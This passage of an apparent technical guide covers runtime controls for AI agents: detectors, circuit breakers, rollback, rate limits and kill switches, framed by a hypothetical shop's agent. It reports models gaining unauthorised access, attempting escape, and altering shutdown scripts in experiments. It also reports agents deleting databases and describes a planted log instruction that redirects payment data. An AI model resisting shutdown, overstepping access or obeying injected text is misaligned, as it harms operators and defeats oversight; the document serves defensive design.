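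He et al. tested the method on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with several cooperating agents. It detected unauthorised tool use and collusion between agents, but two case studies are too few to estimate how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

False alarms are especially worrying with this signal because legitimate work changes. The shop's agent will look unusual during its first stock count or after a move to a new server. An agent with a varied job may have no stable pattern. The model in the Philadelphia case, for example, was working on random web pages.

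A language model used as the monitor can also make mistakes. In Wu's system, one reviewed the previous day's output. It found real faults, including an invented claim, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut off. An unusual pattern is therefore usually a better reason to check an agent than to stop it.

### Why most alarms about rare harm are false

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. A detector catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million actions, there are 100 harmful ones, and the detector catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

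90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.0089,

or about one in 112. If every alarm tripped a breaker, the shop would stop its agent 111 times for nothing for every harmful action it caught.

Auto mode's checker has better figures, though they come from different test sets. Its rate of wrong blocks was 0.4 per cent, and BestHub reports that it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its task. At the same assumed rate of harm, about one block in 49 would be correct. The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent.

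Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. To look for more, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, or one incident per 2.3 million flagged records. Most of the flags weren't mistakes, since internet access can be legitimate, but a breaker that tripped on every flag would have been useless.

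#### Waiting for several alarms

One remedy is to trip the breaker only when at least three of an agent's last ten calls set off an alarm. If false alarms are independent and occur on 1 per cent of harmless calls, the chance of three or more in ten harmless calls is about 1 in 8,800. An agent that makes only harmful calls would still trip the breaker after three or four on average.

The rule almost never catches a single harmful act, such as sending the false police tip or deleting every backup. If one call in ten is harmful, the breaker can reach its threshold of three only with at least two false alarms, so the chance of a trip drops from 90 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

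False alarms are also unlikely to be independent. An unfamiliar but legitimate job can make every call look suspicious. In the extreme case, one in every hundred groups of ten calls produces ten false alarms and the others produce none. The overall false alarm rate is still 1 per cent, but the breaker trips falsely in 1 group in 100 instead of 1 in 8,800.

#### Acting on one alarm

A system has to act on the first alarm for the most serious events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. A single detection blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

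Ending a test when the model tries to escape makes sense. A model has little legitimate reason to try, so false alarms should be rarer than for a vague category such as "unusual behaviour", and ending a test wrongly does little harm. Stopping the shop's agent halfway through repairing the checkout page could do much more harm. In that case, it may be better to hold only the suspicious action for review and let the agent continue reading logs.

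A team can also raise the share of alarms that are correct by checking only the actions that can do serious harm. Suppose 1 in 100 of the million actions can do so, and all 100 harmful actions are in that group. The detector then examines 10,000 actions, catches 90 harmful ones and wrongly flags 99 others. Almost half its alarms are correct, compared with one in 112 when the same detector checks every action.

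Auto mode works roughly this way. According to Samsen Knowledge, it runs tools on a safe list without a check, along with edits to project files, which version control can undo. Only riskier actions go to the classifier. A team could use the toolkit's required rings similarly by sending ring 1 actions to a detector, but this would miss harmful reads, such as opening the file with the shop's payment key. The team would have to add those reads to the detector's list by hand.

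## What happens after a trip

A textbook circuit breaker responds to a trip by blocking every call. That works when a payment service is down, but an agent may be doing several jobs at once, with only one going wrong. If the online shop's operations agent starts editing the wrong files, the edits have to stop immediately, but cutting off its access to the logs as well would only slow the repair of the checkout page.

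### Responses from mild to severe

| Response | Fault it suits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Rising costs, or a service struggling under load | Every action still goes through, only later |
| Demote it to a lower ring | Bad edits with no known cause | The agent can still read secrets and may leak them |
| Require approval | A few risky actions in otherwise good work | A tired reviewer approves a bad one |
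| Quarantine it | A hostile instruction or a stolen identity | Programs it has started may keep running |
| Pause the whole fleet | A fault that many agents share, such as a bad model update | Useful work stops too |

Under Microsoft's draft specification for breakers, a policy violation trips the breaker, but lesser incidents get milder responses. The system sends an alert and slows the agent if spending is unusual, and only adds a log entry and a dashboard notice if tool failures suddenly rise.

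Slowing an agent limits the damage it can do before someone responds. Suppose the shop's agent is stuck in a loop that makes 30 calls a minute at 10 cents each, and someone responds after half an hour. The loop costs $90 at full speed and $9 at a tenth of the speed. But slowing the agent doesn't prevent damage that takes only one call, such as deleting every backup.

An agent demoted to ring 3 can still read logs, so it can keep helping with the diagnosis. But demotion is a poor response to a suspected attack, since reading and searching may be all the attacker needs. In that case the shop should quarantine the agent without trying milder responses first.

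### Work left half done

Suppose the agent deals with the full disk in three steps. It moves the product images to a second disk, configures the website to load them from there, and emails customers that the shop is working again. If the breaker trips after the first step, every product page loses its pictures. A trip at the wrong moment can do more harm than the fault that caused it, so the shop needs a way to finish the work or undo it.

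#### Handing it to a substitute

In the toolkit, a team can register a substitute agent for a session. When the kill switch terminates the first agent, it tries to hand each step in progress to the substitute, and marks a step to be undone if it can't hand it over. Microsoft's specification for rings makes this procedure part of the kill switch. The draft for breakers has no rule for unfinished work, so a team that relies on a breaker has to write one.

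A substitute agent is most useful when the first agent has crashed or its model provider is down. If the first agent was following a hostile instruction, a substitute that receives the same conversation may well follow it too. It would be safer to give the substitute only the original task and a list of completed steps.

AWS recommends planning a chain of fallbacks for each capability. If a tool breaks, the system tries an equivalent tool, then offers a reduced service, then hands the task to a person. If a model is unavailable, the system switches to another model, and if a group of agents can't coordinate, it falls back to a single agent. AWS also recommends telling users when quality has dropped, because a worse answer is hard to recognise without a warning.

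#### Undoing it in reverse

A saga is a series of steps, each with its own undo call, and compensation is the undoing of completed steps. By default, the toolkit retries a failed step twice. If the step still fails, the toolkit runs the undo calls for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

The order matters because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If the shop moved the images back first, the website would look for them on the second disk until the old configuration was restored. Restoring the configuration first doesn't entirely avoid a period when the website can't find the images, but it takes the system back through the same states as before, which the agent's plan had allowed for.

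A step that fails may still have taken effect. In Microsoft's tutorial, a saga proposes a code change, runs tests and deploys the result to a staging environment. If the deployment fails, the saga cancels the tests and withdraws the code change. But a deployment that times out may already have updated half the servers, and the example does nothing about those. Retries can also repeat a step that already worked. If the mail server sends an email but its reply gets lost, two retries could send the customer two more copies. The mail tool can prevent this if every request has a unique number and the tool ignores repeats.

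Some steps can't really be undone. The tutorial's saga ends by notifying the team, and the undo call for that step sends a second message about the failure. A correction may help, but the first message stays in people's inboxes. Irreversible steps therefore belong at the end of a saga, after everything likely to fail. Once the shop has told its customers that the site works, it should usually try to finish any remaining steps, because undoing the earlier ones would make the email false.

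Undo calls can also expire. The toolkit caps the undo period at 24 hours, so if a breaker trips on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday morning, the undo calls will no longer work. Someone has to decide what to do with the unfinished work well before deciding whether the agent can return. The host program should run the undo calls under its own account, since an open breaker might reject calls made under the agent's.

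In the tutorial, if an undo call fails, the system marks the saga as escalated and requests human intervention. According to the hypervisor package's page, Microsoft instead penalises the reputations of the agents involved. A lower trust score would not restore the product images, so the shop would need a person in either case.

### Recovery by timer, by trial or by hand

A timer restores access after a fixed wait, whatever has happened in the meantime. That is reasonable for an overload, which often passes, but most of the tool faults in Iannillo and colleagues' collection lasted until someone fixed them.

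Trial-based recovery, the half-open state of an ordinary breaker, checks whether the fault has gone. The wait before a trial varies widely:

- Microsoft (2025) gives a default of five seconds for breakers on ordinary web requests.
- AWS suggests a trial every 30 seconds.
- Agentic waits five minutes.
- Missy, a small agent project whose breaker is documented in *Circuit Breaker*, starts at one minute and doubles the wait after each failed trial.

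A tool that stays broken for an hour would receive about 120 trial calls on AWS's schedule and 12 on Agentic's. With Missy's doubling, trials happen roughly 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes after the trip, so the tool would receive five, provided the wait has no upper limit. But under doubling, a tool repaired after 32 minutes would stay blocked for another half hour.

One successful payment is good evidence that a payment service is back, but one successful log read is much weaker evidence that an agent has recovered. An agent that fails half its calls passes a single trial half the time and three in a row one time in eight. Three trials are also harder for healthy agents to pass, since an agent that fails 10 per cent of its calls would pass all three only 73 per cent of the time.

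A longer test gives better evidence. Microsoft's draft includes "golden traces", recordings of tasks with known correct results, which a team can replay to check for changes in an agent's output or its sequence of tool calls. By default, a set passes if at least 95 per cent of the recordings match. The shop could run such a set in a test environment before letting a suspended agent return. This should catch a bad model update, but it would miss a hostile log entry that isn't in the recordings, so the agent could pass and then read the same entry again after it returns.

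Finding that entry requires a person, or at least an investigation. AWS argues that relying on people for every recovery scales poorly and can turn routine problems into incidents. If a mail server outage trips the breakers of 100 agents and each reset takes three minutes, one engineer needs five hours to restore them all. A sensible division is to use trials after outages and overloads, and to require a person after policy violations or signs of an attack.

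### Three gaps in the toolkit's recovery

In the public preview, the toolkit's breaker stays open until a person closes it. Its draft specification defines a half-open state, with settings for a 60-second wait and three trial calls, but Microsoft notes that no code enters that state. The agent therefore stays blocked after the wait ends. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, which describes the package containing the breaker, lists the half-open state without this warning.

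The behaviour monitor, which is separate from the breaker, has the opposite problem. According to Microsoft's coordination specification, it automatically releases a quarantined agent after 15 minutes and resets the counts of consecutive failures and refusals to zero. With a limit of 20 consecutive failures, an agent that fails quickly on every call can therefore make about 80 failed calls an hour. An agent copying customer records can do more damage, because the monitor's burst limit allows 100 calls before each quarantine, or roughly 400 an hour.

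Doubling the quarantine each time would greatly reduce failures, limiting the agent to seven rounds, or 140 failed calls, in the first 24 hours. The monitor also keeps a lifetime total of failed calls, which a release doesn't erase, so a team could use it to alert a person after the second quarantine. Teams that also run the breaker are better protected, since it stays open until a person closes it.

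The third gap is that the reference implementation does not enforce quarantine, which Microsoft's specification for rings sets at five minutes by default. The tutorial nevertheless says a quarantined agent can't take new actions, and the package page advertises quarantine before termination. A team that trusted those descriptions could see an agent listed as isolated on a dashboard while the agent was still editing files.

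Microsoft's *Releases*, the toolkit's release notes, mention no fix for any of these gaps up to version 4.1.0 of 9 June 2026. The notes are only summaries, and later versions may behave differently, so each team should test the copy it runs. The team can trip a breaker, wait two minutes and try a call. It can also quarantine a test agent in each component and ask the agent to read a harmless file. For the monitor, it should also cause 20 failures deliberately, wait 16 minutes and check whether the agent is back.

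### Breakers for a whole system

A breaker on one agent can miss a fault that spreads between agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes breakers for entire economies of agents. It discusses the possibility that very general capabilities will first emerge from many specialised agents that trade services, and argues that safety measures should cover their interactions as well as each agent.

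The proposed breakers would monitor signs of trouble across the system, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The first response would be local, such as raising the price of transactions or limiting calls from particularly fast agents. The last would be to pause all non-essential activity. A pause would automatically send the case for analysis, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, where necessary, contained it.

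Tomašev and colleagues also want emergency controls that switch off whole classes of risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves. They point out that if a stopped agent has delegated work, the system must also find and stop the parts running elsewhere. Their paper gives no thresholds and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such a breaker would trip by mistake.

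An ordinary company might simply count how many agents' breakers trip at about the same time. If 100 agents together produce about one false trip a day, the chance of five independent false trips in the same ten minutes is far below one in a billion. Five trips that close together almost certainly have a common cause, but that cause could be a mail server outage, which is no reason to stop agents that don't send mail. The company should probably pause only the agents that share the suspected model, tool or data source.

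The shop also has to decide in advance which agents are essential. If it pauses an agent that screens orders for fraud, it has to either accept orders without screening or stop accepting them.

### The record of stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have used system-wide breakers for decades. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. The 7 per cent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the index didn't fall as far as 13 per cent on any of those days. An industry group that reviewed the halts concluded that they had calmed the market.

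China's experience with stock market circuit breakers was very different. At the start of 2016, it introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5 per cent and a full closure at 7 per cent. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. On 7 January, it hit 7 per cent within about two minutes of reopening after the halt, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

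One explanation is that traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders may trade earlier when a halt looks likely, which can make prices more volatile. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, reaches a similar result with another model, in which the breaker itself makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

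The evidence from real markets is mixed. A 2003 study of daily price limits in Taiwan, by David Cho and colleagues, found that share prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower limit, the one that matters in a crash. China's market was already falling for other reasons, so its two closures can't prove that the breaker caused the rush. They do suggest that a gap of 2 percentage points between a pause and a shutdown was too small. The first two American thresholds are 6 points apart.

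#### Where the comparison fails

A trader sells early to avoid being stuck with falling shares, but an agent has no savings at risk. It might still rush if it detected that a limit was close and its training favored finishing tasks, but the stock market studies are not evidence that agents do this. Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the details of monitoring from agents so that they cannot game it. That is difficult with an open-source toolkit whose default thresholds are public.

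A trading halt gives traders time to read the news and find the money to buy, but a pause alone seldom improves an agent. A halt also leaves every trader's shares unchanged, whereas an agent may be stopped partway through a task, after moving the product images but before updating the configuration. Stopping a company's agents is also harder because they act through dozens of separate services, while an exchange can stop all its trading in one place.

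Exchanges are a more useful model for reopening. If a company releases 100 paused agents at once, all of them may retry their waiting tasks and overload the service that had just recovered. The company could instead release five, wait, and then release the rest in stages, setting the next threshold high enough that a brief burst of retries doesn't pause all the agents again.

### Testing the response

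A team can first estimate how often a breaker trips falsely on real work by running it in observation mode, in which it records when it would have tripped but blocks nothing. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 calls without a false trip (30 days for an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day) give 95 per cent confidence that the false-trip rate is below one in 10,000.

Microsoft has a related method for releasing new versions of an agent. In its example, a new version handles copies of all requests for an hour without affecting anything, then 5 per cent of real traffic for two hours and 25 per cent for four, before it takes over completely. The same stages would work for a new breaker rule, but they would need to last longer because the shop's agent makes only about 42 calls an hour. The example also cancels the rollout when the burn rate exceeds 5. If the package uses the draft's faulty formula, a single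 failed task would be enough to cancel it.

Observation mode leaves the agent unprotected, so any hard gates should stay on. It also doesn't show how the agent behaves after a trip. An agent might respond to a blocked tool by stopping, waiting, or trying another way to get the same result, and a team can only find out which by blocking the tool.

#### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection deliberately causes failures. The 12 kinds of fault in Microsoft's draft include contradictory instructions and a sudden change in an agent's trust score. An experiment can have abort conditions, which end it when a measure reaches a set limit. One example in the package description stops if the agent's success rate falls to 80 per cent or a task costs $5.

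By default, an experiment affects all of an agent's traffic for up to 30 minutes and has no abort conditions. The draft defines the injection function as one that records an event, so a team should confirm that the tool actually failed during the test.

Microsoft scores an experiment by dividing the agent's success rate during the faults by its normal rate, and 90 per cent or more is a pass. In the package's example, the rates are 88 and 98 per cent, so the agent narrowly fails with 89.8 per cent, but the sample code rounds this to a score of 90 out of 100. More importantly, a working breaker can lower the score. If the test gives the shop's agent a hostile instruction and the breaker stops it after two calls, the agent completes fewer tasks than one that carried on. A test of the breaker should instead record how many harmful calls got through, whether the undo calls worked, and how long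 recovery took.

AWS recommends such exercises every quarter, outside the live system, with a target recovery time for each kind of failure. It warns that mechanisms that work separately can fail in combination. The shop might test a mail server outage during a switch to its backup model, since the backup may handle the mail tool's errors differently.

#### Rehearsing the reset

The toolkit's breaker needs a manual reset, so the shop should practise one. In the drill, someone trips the breaker without warning the engineer on duty. The engineer then has to notice the alert, find out why the breaker tripped, finish or undo the interrupted steps, fix the cause, and try one harmless call before restoring full access.

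The alert may fail. When the toolkit can't deliver a message, it records the failure and tries the next channel. If a shop has only one channel and its password has expired, the failure is recorded but nobody receives the alert. The engineer may also lack permission to close the breaker, or may need a gateway that the fault has taken down. If the drill takes six hours on a weekday afternoon, a one-hour undo period is too short, and the shop has to lengthen it or let the host program start the undo without waiting for a person.

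## How rings and breakers compare with rate limits and kill switches

An agent that makes thousands of permitted, successful calls can get past both a ring check and a circuit breaker. A rate limit restricts how many of those calls it can make in a given period, and a kill switch shuts the agent down when the other controls have not stopped the problem.

### How a token bucket limits calls

The Microsoft toolkit limits calls with a token bucket. Each agent has a bucket of tokens, and each call takes one. The bucket refills at a steady rate up to a fixed capacity, called the burst. When it is empty, the toolkit refuses the call. An agent that starts with a full bucket can make at most

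burst + rate × seconds

calls in a given period. In Microsoft's worked example, a ring 3 agent makes 11 calls in quick succession. Its burst is 10, so ten calls succeed and the last one returns an error.

| Ring | Burst | Tokens added per second | Most calls in the first minute | Shortest time for 101 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 3,100 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 1,240 | 3 seconds |
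| 3 | 10 | 5 | 310 | 18 seconds |

By default, agents in ring 1, which are allowed to take irreversible actions, can act ten times as fast as agents that are only allowed to read. Microsoft seems to treat speed as a resource that trusted agents earn, like the number of tools they can run at once. The higher speed suits bulk work, but each extra call can also do the most harm in ring 1.

The specification lets a call take several tokens, but making dangerous calls use more tokens can only slow them to one every two seconds. This is because a call can take at most a full bucket, and every ring's bucket refills in two seconds. The online shop would do better to give each dangerous tool its own bucket, such as one that allows two deletions and then one more every hour.

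The defaults for unknown rings are inconsistent too. The software applies the ring 2 limit when an agent's ring is missing from its table of rate limits, but the stricter ring 3 limits when the ring is missing from its table of resources.

### Limits that clash

The toolkit's coordination specification defines a separate limiter for requests between agents. Microsoft limits each agent to a burst of 20 requests and a rate of 10 per second, and all agents together to a burst of 200 and a rate of 100 per second. If the same calls pass through both limiters, an agent in ring 1 or ring 2 can make at most 620 calls in the first minute, so the two rings no longer differ in speed.

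This limiter identifies agents by a header in each request and groups requests without the header under the name "anonymous". Unless something else verifies the header, an agent could get 20 more calls by inventing a new name whenever its bucket ran out, up to the shared limit. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, warn against this arrangement because it lets an agent choose its own identity. Their system takes the identity from the credential that secures the connection.

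The toolkit can quarantine an agent even if it stays within its rate limit. The behaviour monitor quarantines any agent that makes more than 100 calls in 60 seconds, and the quarantine lasts 15 minutes. A ring 3 agent using its full allowance passes 100 calls after about 18 seconds, and a ring 1 agent does so almost at once.

To avoid this, a team needs to choose the burst and rate so that

burst + 60 × rate ≤ 100.

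A burst of 10 calls with a rate of 1.5 calls per second just satisfies the condition. The alternative is to raise the monitor's threshold, but the same threshold applies to all agents. A value of 3,100 would be high enough for ring 1 but would make the alarm useless for ring 3. Lowering the rates is usually better because an agent that waits for its model before each call rarely needs a higher rate. Agents that run several tools at once may need an exception.

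A refused agent may also make things worse by trying again. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a person reads the error and stops, whereas an agent facing an action the system can't handle "retries hardest". Their system keeps one record per type of undefined action instead of one per attempt, so a looping agent can't fill the log. Microsoft's limiter returns the number of seconds to wait (0.1 in its example). The host program should wait that long and resend the call itself, because passing the error back to the model requires another model call and may prompt a different, possibly worse, attempt.

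### What happens when someone uses the kill switch

Microsoft's specification lists six reasons for killing an agent:

- its behaviour has departed from the expected pattern;
- it keeps exceeding its rate limit;
- it has tried to act above its ring;
- its quarantine has run out;
- its session has run out, which happens after an hour by default and a week at most;
- an operator has decided to stop it.

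Most of these are also reasons for quarantine. The specification has no rule for choosing between isolating an agent for five minutes and terminating it, so a team has to write its own.

The kill switch first tries to hand any unfinished steps to a substitute agent. It then runs a callback, a function the host program has registered for ending this agent, and waits up to five seconds for it to finish. Finally, it records the result and removes the agent from its register.

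Termination fails if the host program never registered a callback, or if the callback crashes or takes longer than five seconds. In each case, the kill switch records that the agent did not terminate but still removes it from the register, so the agent may keep working unregistered. A second attempt would presumably also fail, because the callback is removed too.

The same rule removes any registered substitute. Read literally, this means nobody could use the switch on a substitute that has just taken over the work until the host program registered that agent again. A team should treat every failed termination as an emergency and have another way ready to end the process.

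Even a successful kill takes time. An agent in ring 1 with a full bucket could make 350 calls in five seconds if it keeps working while the switch waits for the callback.

Oswal and Cadeddu describe a system that checks the kill switch every time an agent asks for permission to act, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action. Stopping an agent doesn't require sending it anything or running code inside it. The check has to be fast because every action waits for it, and they argue that operators hesitate to use a slow switch. Their paper describes private pilots but reports no measurements of how well the switch works.

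Refusing an agent's next action doesn't interrupt a call already in progress, and it has no effect on calls that bypass the check. Short-lived credentials help with the bypass. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, credentials last for minutes, and the operator can stop issuing new ones. It seems best to combine a refusal that blocks the next action with a callback that ends the process.

### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

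A callback that runs inside the agent's own process may fail for the same reason someone wants to stop the agent. If a faulty tool has frozen the process, the callback can't run. If the callback prompts the model to finish its current step and exit, the stop depends on how the model responds.

Researchers have tested that response in shutdown experiments, in which a model discovers partway through a task that its computer is about to turn off. Some models have altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could finish, in some runs after being told to allow the shutdown. The settings were artificial and the results varied with the model and the wording, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often an agent at work would resist. They are still a good reason to keep the stop control where the agent can't edit it. A stop script offers little protection if it is in a folder that the shop's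 ring 2 agent can write to.

The operating system can end a process regardless of what the program is doing, and an administrator can revoke the agent's credentials from another machine. Both methods are abrupt and leave any half-done work unfinished. The shop can first ask the agent to stop in an orderly way, as long as the forced stop follows automatically after a few seconds.

### Stop controls required by law

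Some operators will have a legal duty to provide a way to stop their systems. Under the current text of the EU AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

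The rule is not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review reports that the Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, and that the amendment postponing it took effect six days earlier. Annex III covers uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It would probably cover an agent that screens the shop's job applicants, but not the shop's operations agent.

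Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, counts only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. So no finished standard defines a "safe state" for an agent. If a kill switch stopped the shop's agent after it had moved the product images but before it had updated the website, it would be hard to call the result a safe state.

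The European Commission's rules for algorithmic trading require a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, even if the firm has no single program or button for doing so. Microsoft's specification describes killing one agent in one session, so a company with 100 agents would have to add its own way to stop them all with one decision.

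The trading rule covers only orders that have not yet gone through, because a firm can't cancel a completed trade. Companies can build in similar time to cancel an agent's actions. If the shop's mail tool held each message for ten minutes before sending it, an operator who noticed a mistake after eight minutes could cancel every message.

Besides a kill function, the trading rules require firms to block orders that are unusually large or outside set prices, limit the number of messages they send, and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Unlike the toolkit's breaker, this control counts executions whether or not anything has failed.

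The Commission's rule on exceptions is also narrower than elevation in the toolkit. A firm can submit a blocked order only if its risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it, and the exception covers only that trade. An agent elevated to ring 1 can take any ring 1 action for five minutes.

How well these rules work depends on their enforcement. ESMA (2026) issued guidance to national supervisors on areas where their practices had diverged, including pre-trade checks.

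### A bound on the harm before a stop

The harm an agent does before it stops is at most the number of harmful calls it makes multiplied by the harm that one call can do. If h is the greatest harm from one call and T is the time in seconds from the first harmful call until the agent stops, then

harm ≤ (burst + rate × T) × h.

Suppose a ring 1 agent at the shop starts emailing customers about refunds they aren't owed, and an operator stops it after ten minutes. Each email costs the shop $2 in staff time. The default limit allows 100 + 50 × 600 = 30,100 emails, which would cost $60,200. If the agent waits two seconds for its model before each email, it sends about 300, which cost $600, but a script the agent started could come much closer to the limit. With a separate email bucket with a burst of 5 and one token added per minute, the limit is 15 emails, or $30.

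Each control affects a different part of the formula. Rings and hard gates reduce h by refusing the most harmful calls. A rate limit sets the burst and the rate. A breaker can shorten T if the harm shows up in what it counts. A kill switch shortens only the part of T after a person or system has detected the problem. If an operator takes ten minutes to notice, cutting the callback's time limit from five seconds to one hardly changes the result.

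A cap on the total number of calls sets a bound that does not depend on T. If the shop's agent may send 50 emails a day without approval, the bound for that day is 50 × h even if nobody is watching. Over longer periods, the bound increases only when the cap resets.

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of h, which has to include everything a call causes. One call might start a program that continues deleting files after the agent has stopped. Several harmless-looking records may also reveal something together that none of them reveals alone, so leaking them all can do more harm than the total from leaking each one separately. If 20 agents share a fault, the bound is 20 times as large unless they also share a limit.

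### Four cases

The table compares how the four controls would respond to four problems, assuming that every action the agent takes is registered correctly.

| Problem | Ring check | Circuit breaker | Rate limit | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly retry loop | Allows it if the call is permitted | Stops it after a few errors, but misses a loop without errors | Slows only very fast loops | Works once someone notices the bill |
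| One irreversible deletion | Refuses it unless the agent has ring 1 | Acts too late | Allows the first call | Acts too late |
| Slow leak | Allows the reads | Has no errors to count | Allows it | Works only if someone discovers the leak |
| Agent misled during a task | Limits what the attacker can obtain | Trips only if calls fail or break a rule | Limits repeated harm | Stops further actions but undoes nothing |

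#### The retry loop

In *SRE for AI Agents*, Pan mentions an agent that repeated one failed call 847 times at a total cost of $2,000, or about $2.36 per attempt. The toolkit's breaker would have tripped after five failures, at a cost of about $12. The case is extreme, since the longest chain Iannillo and colleagues recorded had 12 retries, but a breaker suits repeated failures better than any of the other three controls.

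The more expensive loop in Pan's article produced no errors, so a breaker that counted errors would not have tripped. Agents in a market research system passed requests back and forth for eleven days and ran up $47,000 in charges without making progress. The team had billing alerts, but alerts only report spending and don't block further calls. Both stories are second-hand, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

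A rate limit would probably not have helped either. The limit for ring 3 lets one agent make about 4.75 million calls in eleven days, so a single agent that spent $47,000 would have reached it only if its calls cost less than a cent each on average. Pan recommends checking the remaining budget before every call and suggests a cap of $5 per session for research agents and $0.50 for agents with specific tasks. Ending the session after an hour would have helped too, since the system spent an average of $178 an hour.

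#### The deletion

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, April 2026) reported that the coding tool Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. (The article mistakenly says that Anthropic operates Cursor.) Nobody could reasonably be expected to notice and respond in nine seconds, and the five-second wait for a callback would have taken more than half of that time.

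In another reported case, Claude Code deleted a developer's files, though TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the account as an allegation. If each deletion had been a separate call, the ring 1 limit would have allowed at most 5,250 in 103 seconds and saved about nine-tenths of the files. But one command can delete a whole folder, and a token bucket counts that as one call.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to mishandled junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to other folders. A command that appears to clear one location can therefore delete files somewhere else. A check on the command's text could easily miss this, but the operating system would have a better chance of catching it by checking the files' real location.

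Rings would stop a deletion like these if the agent was in ring 2 and the deletion required ring 1. This is difficult to set up for coding agents because they often have one general tool for running commands. An agent in ring 2 can't even list a folder if the team registers that tool as irreversible, but it can delete everything if the tool is registered as reversible. The team needs either separate tools for common jobs or a check that examines each command.

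The agent may also have had the necessary permission. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to the production server. The shop's most dependable protection is a second copy of its data that the agent's account can't reach, because that copy survives even if every check fails.

#### The slow leak

Suppose the shop's agent, following an attacker's instructions, reads one customer record a minute and puts it into a web search. It makes two calls a minute. The calls succeed, are read-only and cost little, so the ring check, the breaker and the rate limit all allow them. After 30 days the attacker has 43,200 records.

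The defaults would allow a much faster leak. An agent that makes exactly 100 calls a minute never sets off the burst alarm. If half of those calls each read a record, it can leak 72,000 records in a day.

Lowering the rate only makes the leak take longer. A cap on the number of different customer records an agent may read per task would stop it, since repairing a checkout page should need very few. A rule that blocks outside communication after the agent has read customer data would also stop it. A kill switch is useless until someone finds the leak, which could take months.

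#### The misled agent

Now suppose the agent is repairing the checkout page when it reads a log entry that an attacker planted. The entry contains an instruction to change the configuration file so that payment details also go to an outside address. The agent is in ring 2 and needs to edit that file for its real task. Its trust score is high, it makes one call, and the edit succeeds.

The ring limits what the attacker can do, because it stops the agent from emailing customers or deleting backups. Refused requests for those actions may trip a breaker or set off the monitor, but a careful attacker would not make those requests.

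Stopping the agent would not end this attack, because the changed configuration would keep sending payment details to the attacker until someone restored the old file. The operator therefore also has to review a compromised agent's recent changes, and should keep the agent's records when ending its process. To prevent the edit, the shop needs a hard gate on the content of the change, such as a rule that payment details may go only to the shop's payment provider.

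### The order of the controls

Only the ring check and the hard gates can reliably refuse the first harmful call. Rate limits and breakers restrict how often an agent can repeat it. A person has to approve the riskiest actions, close a breaker after a suspected attack, and use the kill switch when no automatic trigger has fired.

When the shop's agent proposes an action, a sensible order is:

1. **Check whether someone has stopped the agent.** This is one quick lookup, and a stopped agent needs no other checks.
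2. **Take a token from its bucket.** If the ring check came first, an agent could repeat a forbidden request thousands of times a second without using up its allowance.
3. **Check the breakers** for the agent and for the service it wants to use.
4. **Compare the rings** and consult the list of permitted tools.
5. **Apply the hard gates**, leaving any human approval until last. People then see only requests that have passed every automatic check.
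6. **Check again for a stop or an open breaker**, and reserve the cost of the call from the task's budget.

The repeated check matters because an approval can take minutes. If an engineer asks a colleague to approve a deletion and the colleague answers 15 minutes later, someone may have stopped the agent in the meantime.

After the call, the host program records the result and the actual cost to update the breakers and budgets for the next call. Reserving the cost beforehand keeps simultaneous calls from spending the same money.

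The kill switch also needs to work outside this sequence, in case the program that runs the checks has frozen or an agent has bypassed it.
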